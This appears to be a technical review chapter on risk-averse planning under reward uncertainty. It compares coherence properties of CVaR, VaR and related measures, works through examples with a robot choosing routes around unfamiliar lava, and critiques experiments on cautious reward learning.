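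Researchers in finance have proposed conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and call a measure coherent if it meets four of them. Majumdar and Pavone explain these conditions with an imaginary agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must leave a deposit to cover the costs it might cause, and the risk measure determines its size.

- Monotonicity: if one plan costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
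- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a number that is not negative multiplies the deposit by that number.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two plans together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
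| Mean, worst case, CVaR, EVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Variance penalty | No | Yes | No | No |

Majumdar and Pavone list the variance penalty as failing all four conditions. That seems to be a slip, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and doesn't change the variance. Minimax regret doesn't fit in the table because a plan's regret depends on which other plans are available.

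The failure of monotonicity is the most serious. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one robot controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs. A second controller has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better. But with c = 1, the mean cost plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so the robot chooses the second. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 brings it closer to the others, and the variance falls by more than the mean rises.

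VaR is not subadditive, which matters when a route crosses several kinds of unfamiliar terrain. Suppose each of two terrains is independently worth −20 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.25, the VaR of each terrain is 0, so each looks safe. But at least one of them is bad with probability 0.36, so the VaR of crossing both is −20. A planner that added up the VaR of each cell would miss this danger. The CVaR at the same level is −16 for each terrain and −23.2 for both, which is better than −32, the sum of the separate values.

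Subadditivity also means that applying any coherent measure to each cell and adding the results gives a score no higher than applying it to the whole trajectory. For example, adding the minimum reward at each step can be more pessimistic than taking the minimum total reward for the trajectory.

Coherent measures are also closely related to worst-case planning. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure is a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions. CVaR at 60 percent is the lowest average return an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the five lava weights without raising any of them above 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. For the short route, the adversary puts one third on each of the three lowest returns, which gives an average of 7.7. An adversary who could put all the probability on one weight would produce the worst case, and one who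 could change nothing would leave the mean.

In practice, 1/α can be read as the largest factor by which Rob's designers suspect their prior understates the probability of some lava weights. CVaR is then the lowest expected return possible if the prior understates probabilities by no more than that factor. Using CVaR protects somewhat against a wrong prior, but not against one that gives the true reward zero probability, because multiplying zero by 1/α still gives zero.

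Coherence applies to a single assessment of a plan. Majumdar and Pavone also want assessments to be consistent over time, and CVaR can fail this test. Suppose Rob will find out at a fork whether a bridge is open. If it is closed, he returns 0. If it is open, he returns −20, 20 or 20, all equally likely. At α = 2/3, the plan scores 0 at the fork whether or not the bridge is open. But if the bridge is open with probability one half, the plan scores −5 before Rob sets out. This inconsistency disappears if the three returns come from three candidate rewards and Rob averages over the state of the bridge under each candidate before applying CVaR. The averages are −10, 10 and 10, so the plan scores 0 from the start.

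### The number of samples as a risk setting

A worst-case planner tends to become more cautious as it draws more samples, because it is less likely to miss a bad candidate such as the lava weight of −20. If the posterior for a weight is a bell curve, the lowest of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and with more draws it is on average even lower. The table applies this to the deployment map, using a lava weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

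| Draws | Average lowest draw, in standard deviations | Lowest lava weight | Longest detour Rob accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | −15.4 | 19 dirt cells |
| 100 | −2.51 | −25.1 | 29 dirt cells |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −32.4 | 36 dirt cells |

Rob's beliefs about lava are the same in all three rows, but increasing the number of draws nearly doubles the detour he will accept. The extra computation makes the robot more cautious without making the estimate more accurate, because a bell curve has no lowest value for the estimate to approach. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, conclude that a true worst case makes no sense for a distribution without bounds. For a bounded distribution, the worst case adds nothing to a list of the possible values.

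They treat the sample size as a deliberate choice instead. We can rank all possible reward functions by how well a given policy does under each, from the 0th percentile to the 100th. The mean weights all percentiles equally, VaR puts all the weight on one percentile, CVaR spreads it equally over the lowest ones, and the worst case puts it all at zero. The average worst result of N draws puts weight N(1 − η)^(N−1) on percentile η, written as a fraction. This weight is the same for every percentile when N = 1 and concentrates near the bottom as N grows, with most of it below η = 1/N.

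Chen and Bowling extend this to k-of-N measures, in which the planner draws N candidates and averages the k worst. Setting k equal to N gives the mean, and setting k to 1 with a large N comes close to the worst case. If k and N grow while k/N stays fixed, the measure approaches CVaR at level k/N. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, applied these measures to uncertainty about rewards, using 1-of-20, 1-of-10 and 5-of-10 as levels of caution.

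The k-of-N method draws a new sample at every round of planning, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe planning with one fixed sample. The difference can matter a good deal when the sample is small, because Rob's caution then depends partly on chance if the sample is fixed. With two draws from the five lava weights, the short route's lowest return averages 8.4, so a planner that averages over many pairs takes the detour. A planner with a single pair crosses the lava whenever the pair doesn't include −20, which happens 64 percent of the time.

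Brown and Niekum correct for this luck when they estimate a quantile. To be 95 percent confident that their estimate is at least the 95th percentile of regret, they take a slightly higher value from the sorted sample. With 100 samples their formula selects the 99th value instead of the 95th, and with 1,000 it selects the 961st instead of the 950th. The estimate becomes less cautious as the sample grows, because it approaches the 95th percentile.

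The scenario approach, an optimisation method, provides a guarantee for the minimum itself. To make a constraint hold for almost all values of an uncertain quantity, it enforces the constraint for N random draws of that quantity. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) states the guarantee for convex problems: with probability at least 1 − δ, the solution violates the constraint for a new draw with probability at most ε.

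Worst-case planning has this form if Rob can choose at random among routes. He picks expected feature counts μ and a score z, and makes z as high as possible while keeping wᵢ · μ ≥ z for every sampled candidate wᵢ. A violation is a new draw from the posterior under which the plan returns less than z. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) gives the bound in terms of a Beta distribution, which for d decision variables is the same as

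P(violation probability > ε) ≤ Σᵢ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With four terrain features, there are five decision variables: the four counts and z. A sample of 100 gives 97.6 percent confidence that the plan's probability of falling below its score is at most 0.1. A sample of 1,000 gives 97.1 percent confidence that this probability is at most 0.01.

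The guarantee in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* requires independent draws, but the usual methods of sampling a posterior produce successive draws that are similar. Brown and Niekum keep only one draw out of every few for this reason. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the posterior. If Rob's designers gave terrible lava too little probability, drawing more samples will not correct that.

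### Combining the average with the tail

Brown and colleagues use the mean and CVaR together. Their method, BROIL (short for the title of their paper), looks for the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

In this formula, R is the uncertain reward function, ψ measures how well the policy does under R, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary average, and λ = 0 gives pure CVaR. The formula includes the average because a planner that considers only unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

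On the deployment map, with CVaR over the worst 20 percent, the short route scores 14λ − 4(1 − λ), so Rob crosses when λ exceeds 0.78. Taking CVaR over the worst 60 percent instead lowers this threshold to 0.37. The combined measure is coherent because it is a weighted average of two coherent measures.

BROIL has two versions, one where ψ is the policy's expected return and one where it is baseline regret. Baseline regret is the policy's expected return minus the demonstrator's under the same candidate reward, so despite the name, a higher value is better. Brown and colleagues note that the distribution over rewards can come from inverse reward design. In that case there is no demonstrator, so the natural baseline would be the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced in training, which is the training reference point from worst-case planning.

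An example from *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows how the two versions can give different results. A gridworld has a top route, a bottom route and two candidate rewards. An expert takes the top route. Huang and colleagues assume that the expert's return may be up to 25 below the best possible, so both candidates are consistent with this choice.

| Route | Return under first candidate | Return under second candidate | Lowest return | Lowest return minus the expert's | Largest regret against the best route |
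|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |

A planner that maximises the lowest return takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. A planner that compares its return with the expert's stays on the top route, because the bottom route returns less than the expert's under the first candidate. Minimax regret also leads to the bottom route, because it compares each route with the best one available rather than with the expert's.

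Suppose the two candidates are equally likely and CVaR covers the worst half. The return version of BROIL then takes the bottom route at every λ, because that route has the higher average and the higher minimum. In the baseline version, the top route, which is the expert's, scores 0 and the bottom route scores 5λ − 10(1 − λ), so the robot leaves the top route only when λ exceeds two thirds.

Huang and colleagues prefer the bottom route and argue that it is more robust because their method assumes no probabilities for the candidates. But the expert's choice of the top route is evidence for the first candidate. Compared with the bottom route, the top route returns 10 more if the first candidate is true and 20 less if the second is. If the two candidates are equally likely beforehand and the expert chooses according to the designer model with β = 0.1, the posterior probability of the first candidate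 is 0.86. The top route then has an average return of 95.8. With CVaR over the worst 10 percent, the return version of BROIL takes the top route when λ exceeds about 0.78, and the baseline version takes it at every λ.

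## Later tests of adjustable caution

Since 2017, researchers have tested several of these risk measures, but seldom on a posterior inferred from a written proxy. Their robots usually learned about the reward from demonstrations or from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. In some tests, the researchers made up the distribution. A planner works the same way whatever the source of its distribution, so the results are still relevant to choosing a risk measure. They provide less evidence about how wide or accurate a posterior inferred from a proxy would be.

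### Terrain missing from the demonstrations

The experiment by Huang and colleagues resembles Lavaland most closely. An expert moved through a 10-by-10 gridworld with four kinds of terrain, and the robot then had to cross a 50-by-50 gridworld that also had a fifth. The robot considered every candidate reward under which the expert's return was within 0.5 of the best possible, but didn't assign these rewards probabilities as a posterior would. It looked for the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set, and never entered the fifth terrain. A comparison robot, which had the correct weights for the four familiar terrains and a random weight for the fifth, did enter it.

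This result follows almost directly from the set-up. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and the demonstrations give no information about a terrain that the expert could not visit. For any route across the fifth terrain, the worst candidate therefore gives that terrain a weight of −1, the lowest possible. As in Lavaland, the researchers gave the unfamiliar terrain no true value and reported only how much of each route crossed each terrain, so the test doesn't show how much reward the robot lost by taking detours. A variant with unreliable moves is a little more informative. In that variant, the robot kept farther away from unknown terrain, as it should when it might slip into that terrain.

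A second experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how evidence can make a robot less cautious. In CartPole, a standard control task, a cart balances a pole while moving along a track. The researchers added a blue block on the left and a yellow block on the right, and didn't tell the robot what passing either would do. The robot first learned from an expert who had practised with only the blue block and kept to the right. It stayed in a narrow range near the centre and avoided both blocks. The researchers then added a second expert, who had practised with only the yellow block and had also travelled to the right. The robot still used the same worst-case rule, but it now ranged farther to the right because the second expert's behaviour ruled out the candidates in which the yellow block was very bad.

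Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, moved the problem to a more realistic setting, a simulated ground vehicle driving through a village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person had demonstrated driving on asphalt in a part of the village without mud. Each terrain could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate rewards. The demonstrations produced a posterior over these candidates.

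The researchers then reduced this posterior to one weight per terrain. They measured the uncertainty of each weight by its entropy, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (all values equally likely). If the entropy reached a threshold, the vehicle used the lowest possible weight, −2. Otherwise it used the posterior mean. They compared two versions of this method, one with a nearly uniform prior and one with a prior that already ranked the terrains, against a method that fits a single reward to the demonstrations.

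| | Weight of grass | Weight of mud | Share of time in mud, three test routes | Path length, three test routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, uniform prior | −0.258 | −0.687 | 20.9%, 0%, 0% | 335.8, 436.0, 454.6 |
| Posterior, informed prior | −0.687 | −1.253 | 6.2%, 0%, 0% | 343.4, 431.0, 492.6 |
| Single fitted reward | −0.304 | 0 | 31.2%, 17.2%, 89.9% | 327.0, 267.2, 465.0 |

The demonstrations contained no mud, so the single fitted reward kept mud at its starting value of 0, which ranked it above grass. The vehicles with a posterior spent much less time in mud. On the second route, avoiding it made their paths more than 60 percent longer, but on the third, the vehicle with the uniform prior avoided the mud and also took the shortest path.

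Ellis and colleagues attribute mud's low weight to its high uncertainty, but their rule for uncertain terrain never took effect. The rule applied only above an entropy of 0.99, and mud's entropy was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Every weight in the first two rows is therefore a posterior mean, and the vehicle avoided mud because mud's expected weight was low. The four permitted weights average −0.5, so the expected weight would be negative even with no information about mud.

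The experiment tests a pessimistic set of candidates rather than a risk measure. A lower threshold would have triggered the cautious rule, but it would not have helped. At 0.95, with the uniform prior, grass and mud would both have received a weight of −2, so the vehicle could no longer have preferred one to the other.

### Trading average return for a better tail

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL, which mixes the average return with CVaR, on two small problems. In one, which has no demonstrations, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive, but leaving an old machine alone might cause damage of uncertain cost. Each machine passes through four stages of ageing. The researchers chose a prior in which the cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a tail that gets longer as the machine ages.

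The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and applied CVaR to the worst 1 percent, or 20 of them. A planner that maximised the average never replaced anything. One that maximised CVaR alone always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes, at random, in the second and third. Planners that weighed both objectives could give up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail. BROIL should produce this trade-off, since they measured the results on the same distribution they used for planning. They didn't test what happens when the true costs come from a different distribution.

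The other problem is the gridworld with white and red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from a posterior inferred from a single demonstration on white cells. The most cautious policy crossed a red cell when it used plain returns, but not when it used baseline regret. An example with two candidates and invented routes shows how the reference point reverses the choice. The short cut crosses two white cells and one red cell, and the long way crosses six white cells, the same number as the demonstration.

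| | Short cut | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Return if white is −0.6 and red is −0.8 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Return if white is −0.1 and red is −0.995 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Lowest return | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Lowest return minus the demonstration's | −0.6 | 0 |

If plans are judged by plain returns, the greatest risk is that every cell carries a large penalty, which favors the short cut because it crosses fewer cells. Subtracting the demonstration's return removes this risk, because the demonstrator would have incurred those penalties too. The remaining risk is that red cells are much worse than white ones. The reference point therefore matters at least as much as the choice of CVaR for a designer who wants a robot to avoid unfamiliar ground.

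The gridworld also shows why probabilities help. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, an older method that guards against every reward within a fixed range, including rewards that contradict the demonstration. Under some of those rewards white cells are good, so visiting fewer of them than the demonstrator did counts as a loss. LPAL's policy avoided red but tried to match the demonstrator's count of white cells exactly. It moved largely at random and didn't always reach the exit quickly. Both versions of BROIL did better across the posterior, because the posterior gives little weight to rewards under which the demonstration would be a poor choice.

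### Caution in continuous control

BROIL solves for the whole policy at once and needs a known environment with a limited number of states. Javed and colleagues adapted it to robots that move continuously and learn by trial and error. Their version, PG-BROIL, repeatedly runs the current policy, scores the runs under every candidate reward, and adjusts the policy to improve the mixture of average and CVaR. In each adjustment, a candidate with probability pᵢ has the weight

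pᵢ · (λ + (1 − λ)/α) if its return is in the worst fraction α, and pᵢ · λ otherwise

The first three tests used priors that the researchers had chosen. In the pointmass task, a robot heads for a goal and can save distance by crossing a grey region. Each step there adds an uncertain amount b to the reward:

| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

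Crossing the grey region is beneficial on average (+5) but has a 5 percent chance of disaster. With a high λ, the robot cut straight across. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and with a low λ it took a longer path almost entirely outside it. The printed reward formula subtracts b, which would make −500 a gain, but the text describes it as a loss, and the trained robots behaved accordingly.

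These values of λ mean little outside this task. Javed and colleagues applied CVaR to the worst 4 percent of outcomes, all of which come from the candidate with −500. The grey region therefore contributes 5λ − 500(1 − λ) to the objective per step, which is positive only if λ exceeds 0.99. The robot crossed the region at lower values of λ because the reward also subtracts the squared distance to the goal at every step, which penalizes detours. Measuring distance in different units would have changed the λ at which the robot went around.

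The same calculation shows that CVaR equalled the worst case in this test, as it did in the other two tests with chosen priors. One was a version of CartPole with seven equally likely rewards, where the worst 5 percent lies within the worst candidate. The other, Reacher, has a jointed arm that can pass through a red area on its way to a target. The area brings a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a loss of 2 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so CVaR, which covered the worst 10 percent, included only the loss. In all three tests the robots became more cautious as λ fell, but this shows the effect of mixing the average with the minimum, not any advantage of CVaR over the minimum.

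Pure caution also caused problems in training. In the pointmass task, the policy learned at λ = 0 had a lower average and a lower CVaR than the one learned at λ = 0.2. The exact solution at λ = 0 has the highest possible CVaR by definition, so the training must have failed to find it. Javed and colleagues suspect this happened because a candidate's weight in the formula jumps as it enters or leaves the tail. They also tried entropic risk, which changes smoothly, and got similar results overall, so the jump may not be the whole explanation. At low λ, the entropic policy crossed the edge of the grey region, which the CVaR policy avoided.

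### Posteriors learned from preferences

Javed and colleagues then replaced the chosen priors with posteriors inferred from preferences between demonstrations. This is much closer to inverse reward design, because the researchers don't choose which weights the evidence leaves undetermined. In the TrashBot task, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. One researcher steered the robot to produce demonstrations and supplied three preferences between pairs of them. In a second version of Reacher, the arm learned from five preferences between demonstrations that never entered the red area. At deployment, the red area sometimes lay between the arm and its target.

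| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey | Reacher: steps in red area | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (copies the actions) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL (learns to produce similar behaviour) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL (GAIL with CVaR over trajectories) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
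| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The comparison between the last two rows matters most because both robots had the same posterior. The Lavaland experiments lacked this comparison. In Reacher, the cautious arm spent 1.7 steps in the red area, compared with 13.5 for the arm that used the mean. The cautious arm also spent slightly more time at the target. GAIL and RAIL stayed out of the red area almost as well as the cautious arm but hardly ever reached the target. RAIL is also cautious, but about chance in outcomes under a single reward function, and this kind of caution didn't help.

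The mean planner's poor result in Reacher was partly due to chance. The preferences contained no information about the red area, and its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior samples. If the prior treats good and bad as equally likely, the exact mean should be close to zero. Javed and colleagues kept only 20 samples, whose mean happened to be positive, so the arm moved toward the area. If the mean had been negative, the same planner would have avoided the area without any risk measure. A cautious planner is less affected by this chance variation, because a set of 20 samples almost always includes some in which the area is bad.

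The TrashBot result is less expected, because the cautious robot was the more active one. White ground is a feature in this task, and the robots in the preferred demonstrations spent most of their time on it, so the mean reward gave a step on white ground about the same weight as a piece of trash. Over 100 steps, a robot that stayed on white ground would earn about 100 units, and collecting eight pieces of trash would add only 8 percent. In some samples from the posterior, however, white ground had a negative weight. A robot that also had to do well under those samples could not rely on staying on white ground, so it collected trash.

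But a perfect planner for the mean reward would still have collected the eight extra units. The robot didn't, probably because such a small improvement was hard for the learning algorithm to detect. Much of the gap between 8.4 and 1.6 may therefore reflect how easy each objective is to learn rather than the value of caution itself. In a separate run reported in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.20 pieces of trash and took 2.04 steps in the grey area. It again had the advantage in trash, but it no longer avoided the grey area almost perfectly.

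Results on a third task, the Atari game Boxing, fit this account. The features were hitting the opponent, being hit, and staying away. The mean reward gave a high weight to hitting and left out the risk of being hit in return. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 points (hits landed minus hits taken), while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. These averages come from only three training runs.

Javed and colleagues report a best λ of 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, and they used 0.15 for Reacher. A designer would have to choose λ before seeing the results, and these three values give little guidance. With 20 equally weighted samples in TrashBot, the worst 5 percent is a single sample, so CVaR was again the minimum.

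*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also applies CVaR to rewards learned from preferences, but focuses on uneven evidence. In a fixed set of comparisons, people may have judged some trajectories many times and others only once or twice. The usual method fits one reward to all the comparisons and ignores this difference. The paper's method, UA-PbRL, estimates the probability that each trajectory is preferred to an average one, and uses a Beta distribution to represent the uncertainty in that estimate.

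A Beta distribution's two parameters can be read as votes for and against. A trajectory with 8 votes for and 2 against has the same estimated probability, 0.8, as one with 80 for and 20 against, but the standard deviation is 0.12 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The method carries this difference into a distribution over rewards, so a robot that maximises CVaR prefers the well-tested trajectory. In an illustration by Xu and colleagues, the robot takes a longer route that people have compared often instead of a shorter one that they have rarely compared.

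In the reported experiments, UA-PbRL did better than other methods in maze navigation and robot control, especially in the worst cases. It also worked for adjusting a language model to human preferences. BROIL averages over chance events under each candidate reward, then applies CVaR only to the differences between candidates. UA-PbRL instead applies CVaR to a distribution of returns that also includes chance in how the environment responds. A robot using it may therefore avoid a route because its wheels sometimes slip there, even if everyone agrees on the reward.

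### Asking about candidate proxies

Liampas's experiment has the posterior most like that of inverse reward design. A robot on a 12-by-12 grid shows a simulated person several candidate proxies, and the person picks the one that leads to the best behaviour on each of several maps. Each answer updates the posterior much as a written proxy would. Meanwhile the robot has to act, and Liampas compared four ways of scoring each cell: the average reward minus 1 or 100 times the variance, and the lowest reward in a sample of 10 or 100.

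A coefficient of 1, which subtracts the variance once, gave the best combination of low regret and low uncertainty and reached the best possible behaviour soonest. The strictest settings kept the robot close to its starting cell. Suppose the goal has an average reward of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its variance is 0.09. The goal scores 4.91 with a coefficient of 1 but −4 with a coefficient of 100. At 100, the robot avoids the goal even though its uncertainty about the reward is fairly small. Liampas calls this behaviour "blindness to success".

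The result favours mild caution but doesn't show that a variance penalty is better than a minimum. In this gridworld, a variance penalty with a coefficient of 1 may just be less cautious than a minimum over ten samples. Liampas didn't test a minimum over two or three samples, or any rule that scores a whole route at once.

Liampas also compared the cautious planner with one that used only the average reward, measuring both by the true reward. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, the cautious planner's returns were less uncertain but much lower. The loss disappeared at about the time the average-reward planner became optimal, since the posterior had by then settled on one reward. In the basic version, with five maps in each batch, this took six questions. When new features kept appearing from batch to batch, the robot needed about 40 updates to the posterior instead of at most 30.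 Early in that test, the cautious planner's returns were about half as uncertain as the other planner's.

### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Liu and colleagues do start from a written proxy, but instead of a posterior they use the set of all rewards that have a chosen correlation r with it under a reference policy. For a given policy π, they work out the worst such reward exactly. With p standing for the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the policy's worst-case value is

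r · E_π[p] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[p]²)

Here E_π[p] is the average proxy reward under the new policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time between situations. Worst-case planning becomes maximising the proxy minus a penalty. The penalty leaves out the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy accounts for.

Suppose the reference robot divides its time equally between four rooms. The proxy is +1 in rooms A and B and −1 in rooms C and D, and r is 0.4. A robot that stays in room A has an average proxy of 1 and a χ² of 3, so its worst-case value is 0.4 − 0.92 × 1.41 = −0.90. A robot that divides its time equally between A and B has the same average proxy but a χ² of 1, so its penalty is zero and its worst-case value is 0.4. The proxy could be badly wrong about room A if it is wrong in the opposite direction about room B, so spending equal time in both cancels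 the errors. The cautious robot therefore splits its time between the two rooms with the high proxy instead of copying the reference policy and visiting all four.

The researchers tested the new planner on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin control and tomato watering, and on language-model training. They compared it with ORPO, a method from *Correlated Proxies* that uses the proxy minus a penalty on the whole of χ². The new planner had better worst-case returns in every test, as expected, since it optimises exactly that quantity. It also stayed competitive on the true reward.

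A fairer test used the traffic and pandemic tasks. Liu and colleagues kept the trained policies fixed and drew 1,000 random reward functions at each of several levels of correlation, including levels they had not used in training. Some of these rewards depended on features missing from the proxy, such as political costs in the pandemic task. At most levels, the worst-case planner's returns were higher on average and varied less than ORPO's. A version restricted to linear rewards did best at certain levels, but lost its advantage when the true reward used features it did not include.

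Part of the improvement came from training a classifier for longer. Both methods use this classifier to estimate how often each policy visits a situation, and the original ORPO trained it only briefly. With longer training, ORPO itself spent much less time in situations that the reference policy never visits. The worst-case reward has no lower limit in those situations, so Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories that entered them from the worst-case scores and separately reported how much time each policy spent there. The worst-case scores therefore measure only how the planner handles uncertain rewards in familiar situations.

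### What the pattern supports

If the true reward is a random draw from the posterior, no planner can earn more on average than one that maximises the posterior mean, because that average is what it maximises. On the deployment map with lava, a thousand robots facing a thousand lava weights drawn from the posterior would earn more in total by crossing, although a fifth of them would do badly. The results from Liampas fit this argument. The simulated person answered roughly as the inference assumed, the posterior was sound, and caution reduced the true reward while it lasted.

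In TrashBot and Boxing, a cautious robot earned more than one that used the mean, so something other than the risk measure must have been flawed, such as the small number of samples, the prior or the learning algorithm. Real posteriors have such flaws too, which is an argument for caution. But the size of the gain depends on the flaw, and a gain measured in one task doesn't carry over to another.

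The experiments give little reason to prefer one risk measure to another. CVaR often coincided with the minimum, and replacing it with entropic risk changed little. The reference point and the range of permitted weights had clearer effects. The reference point determined whether the robot took the short cut in the gridworld with red cells, and the range of weights determined how it would treat mud or a fifth terrain. A designer should probably consider both before choosing a risk measure.

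The evidence is stronger for avoiding the most extreme settings. Pure CVaR trained badly in the pointmass task, and on the 12-by-12 grid, heavy penalties kept the robot near its start. A better learning algorithm would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from the objective itself. None of the experiments shows how to find a good intermediate setting in advance.

None of these tests has a robot infer the posterior from a proxy reward written by a person and then compares several risk measures in a new environment. The tests with unfamiliar terrain also seldom include terrain that turns out to be valuable. A map with both lava and gold, each unknown to the designer, would show the benefits and drawbacks of a given level of caution.

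## Is avoiding the unfamiliar the right response?

The argument for using a worst-case planner to steer Rob away from lava has four premises:

1. A proxy reward gives little information about features that were absent from training.
2. The posterior therefore keeps candidate rewards under which those features are very bad.
3. The agent should count those bad candidates for more than their probability.
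4. The agent has a familiar and acceptable alternative.

If all four premises hold, the agent should avoid whatever is unfamiliar. Lavaland satisfies them more or less by construction, because its score counts every visit to lava as a mistake. In other environments, each premise can fail. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a pot of gold.

### What a proxy can reveal about unfamiliar terrain

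The first premise follows from the designer model, which left all five lava weights equally likely in the two-route example. More evidence of the same kind doesn't narrow them down. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study agents that learn from demonstrations. Even if such an agent knows the expert's policy exactly, many reward functions fit that policy, and these can imply different behaviour in a new environment.

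The premise is slightly too strong for proxies, because a designer can write a weight for something she has never tested. Suppose Alice has read about volcanoes and gives lava a weight of −50, although her training map has no lava. A person reading her formula would take this as a warning, but Rob ignores it, as he does any weight that had no effect in training. He could treat the written weights themselves as evidence, but he would then need a way to tell whether Alice chose a zero deliberately or left it there because she never thought about lava.

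### How the prior sets the level of caution

The posterior for an unfamiliar feature is usually the same as the prior, so it includes very bad candidates only if Rob's designers put them in the prior. The table again uses the deployment map, where the short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, the detour crosses ten dirt cells, and the target is worth 20.

| Possible lava weights, equally likely | Average return of short route | Lowest return of short route | Worst-case choice | Longest detour Rob accepts |
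|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 21 | 16 | Short route | 3 dirt cells |
| −5, 0, 5 | 16 | 11 | Short route | 8 dirt cells |
| −20, 0, 20 | 16 | −4 | Detour | 23 dirt cells |
| −100, 0, 100 | 16 | −84 | Detour | 103 dirt cells |

Rob isn't cautious at all if the prior contains no very bad weights, but with a wide symmetric prior he will walk past a hundred cells of dirt to avoid one of lava. Nothing Alice wrote or tested favours one prior over another.

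A neutral prior doesn't settle the matter, because Lazzati and Metelli show that neutrality is hard to define. They find that a planner that minimises its largest regret faces infinite regret under every policy unless the size of the rewards is limited. The usual limit is a range from −1 to 1, and it isn't clear what bias this introduces compared with any other limit.

They also prove that a uniform prior over that range can favour some policies over others. For example, suppose door A leads to one room and door B leads to a corridor with two rooms, and the values of the three rooms are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The best room is behind door B with probability 2/3, so Rob starts out believing that Alice probably wants him to go through B, only because of the floor plan.

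Lazzati and Metelli's remedy is to limit the value of the best policy and the value lost by departing from it, instead of limiting the rewards. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability of being the best one. But the resulting prior depends on the environment, so a prior that gives every route on the training map the same chance of being best may not do so on the deployment map.

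### Should bad candidates count for more than their probability?

With the five lava weights used earlier (−20, −5, 0, 5 and 10), the short route returns 14 on average and the detour returns 10. The average of 14 already includes the one-in-five chance of a return of −4. If the returns measure how much each outcome matters to Alice, and if Rob's probabilities are right, the detour leaves her 4 units worse off on average with no offsetting benefit. Giving the −20 candidate more weight than its probability therefore needs a separate reason.

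One reason for caution is distrust of the prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, plan for the worst case because they have a set of candidate rewards but no probabilities for them. Rob has probabilities, but no evidence supports the ones for lava. This is a good reason for caution about lava but a poor one for grass, because Alice's proxy provides evidence about grass. A planner could average over the grass weight and take the minimum only over the lava weight, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the minimum over both.

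Distrust also has to be strong enough to change the decision. If the other four lava weights stay equally likely, the detour has the higher average return only when the probability of −20 exceeds about 0.38. Rob's designers would have to suspect that they had understated the danger by nearly half, though they might equally have overstated it.

Another reason to avoid the unfamiliar is that some losses can't be undone. Suppose a lava weight of −20 means that lava destroys Rob, who would otherwise have made three more trips worth 10 each. Counting those trips adds 30 to the loss in that case and lowers the short route's average from 14 to 8. A planner that maximises the average now takes the detour without any aversion to risk. Once the planner counts the whole loss, its permanence gives no further reason for caution. But somebody has to include the lost trips in the candidate rewards, and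 a designer who never thought of lava won't have done that. Extra caution may be a crude but useful substitute.

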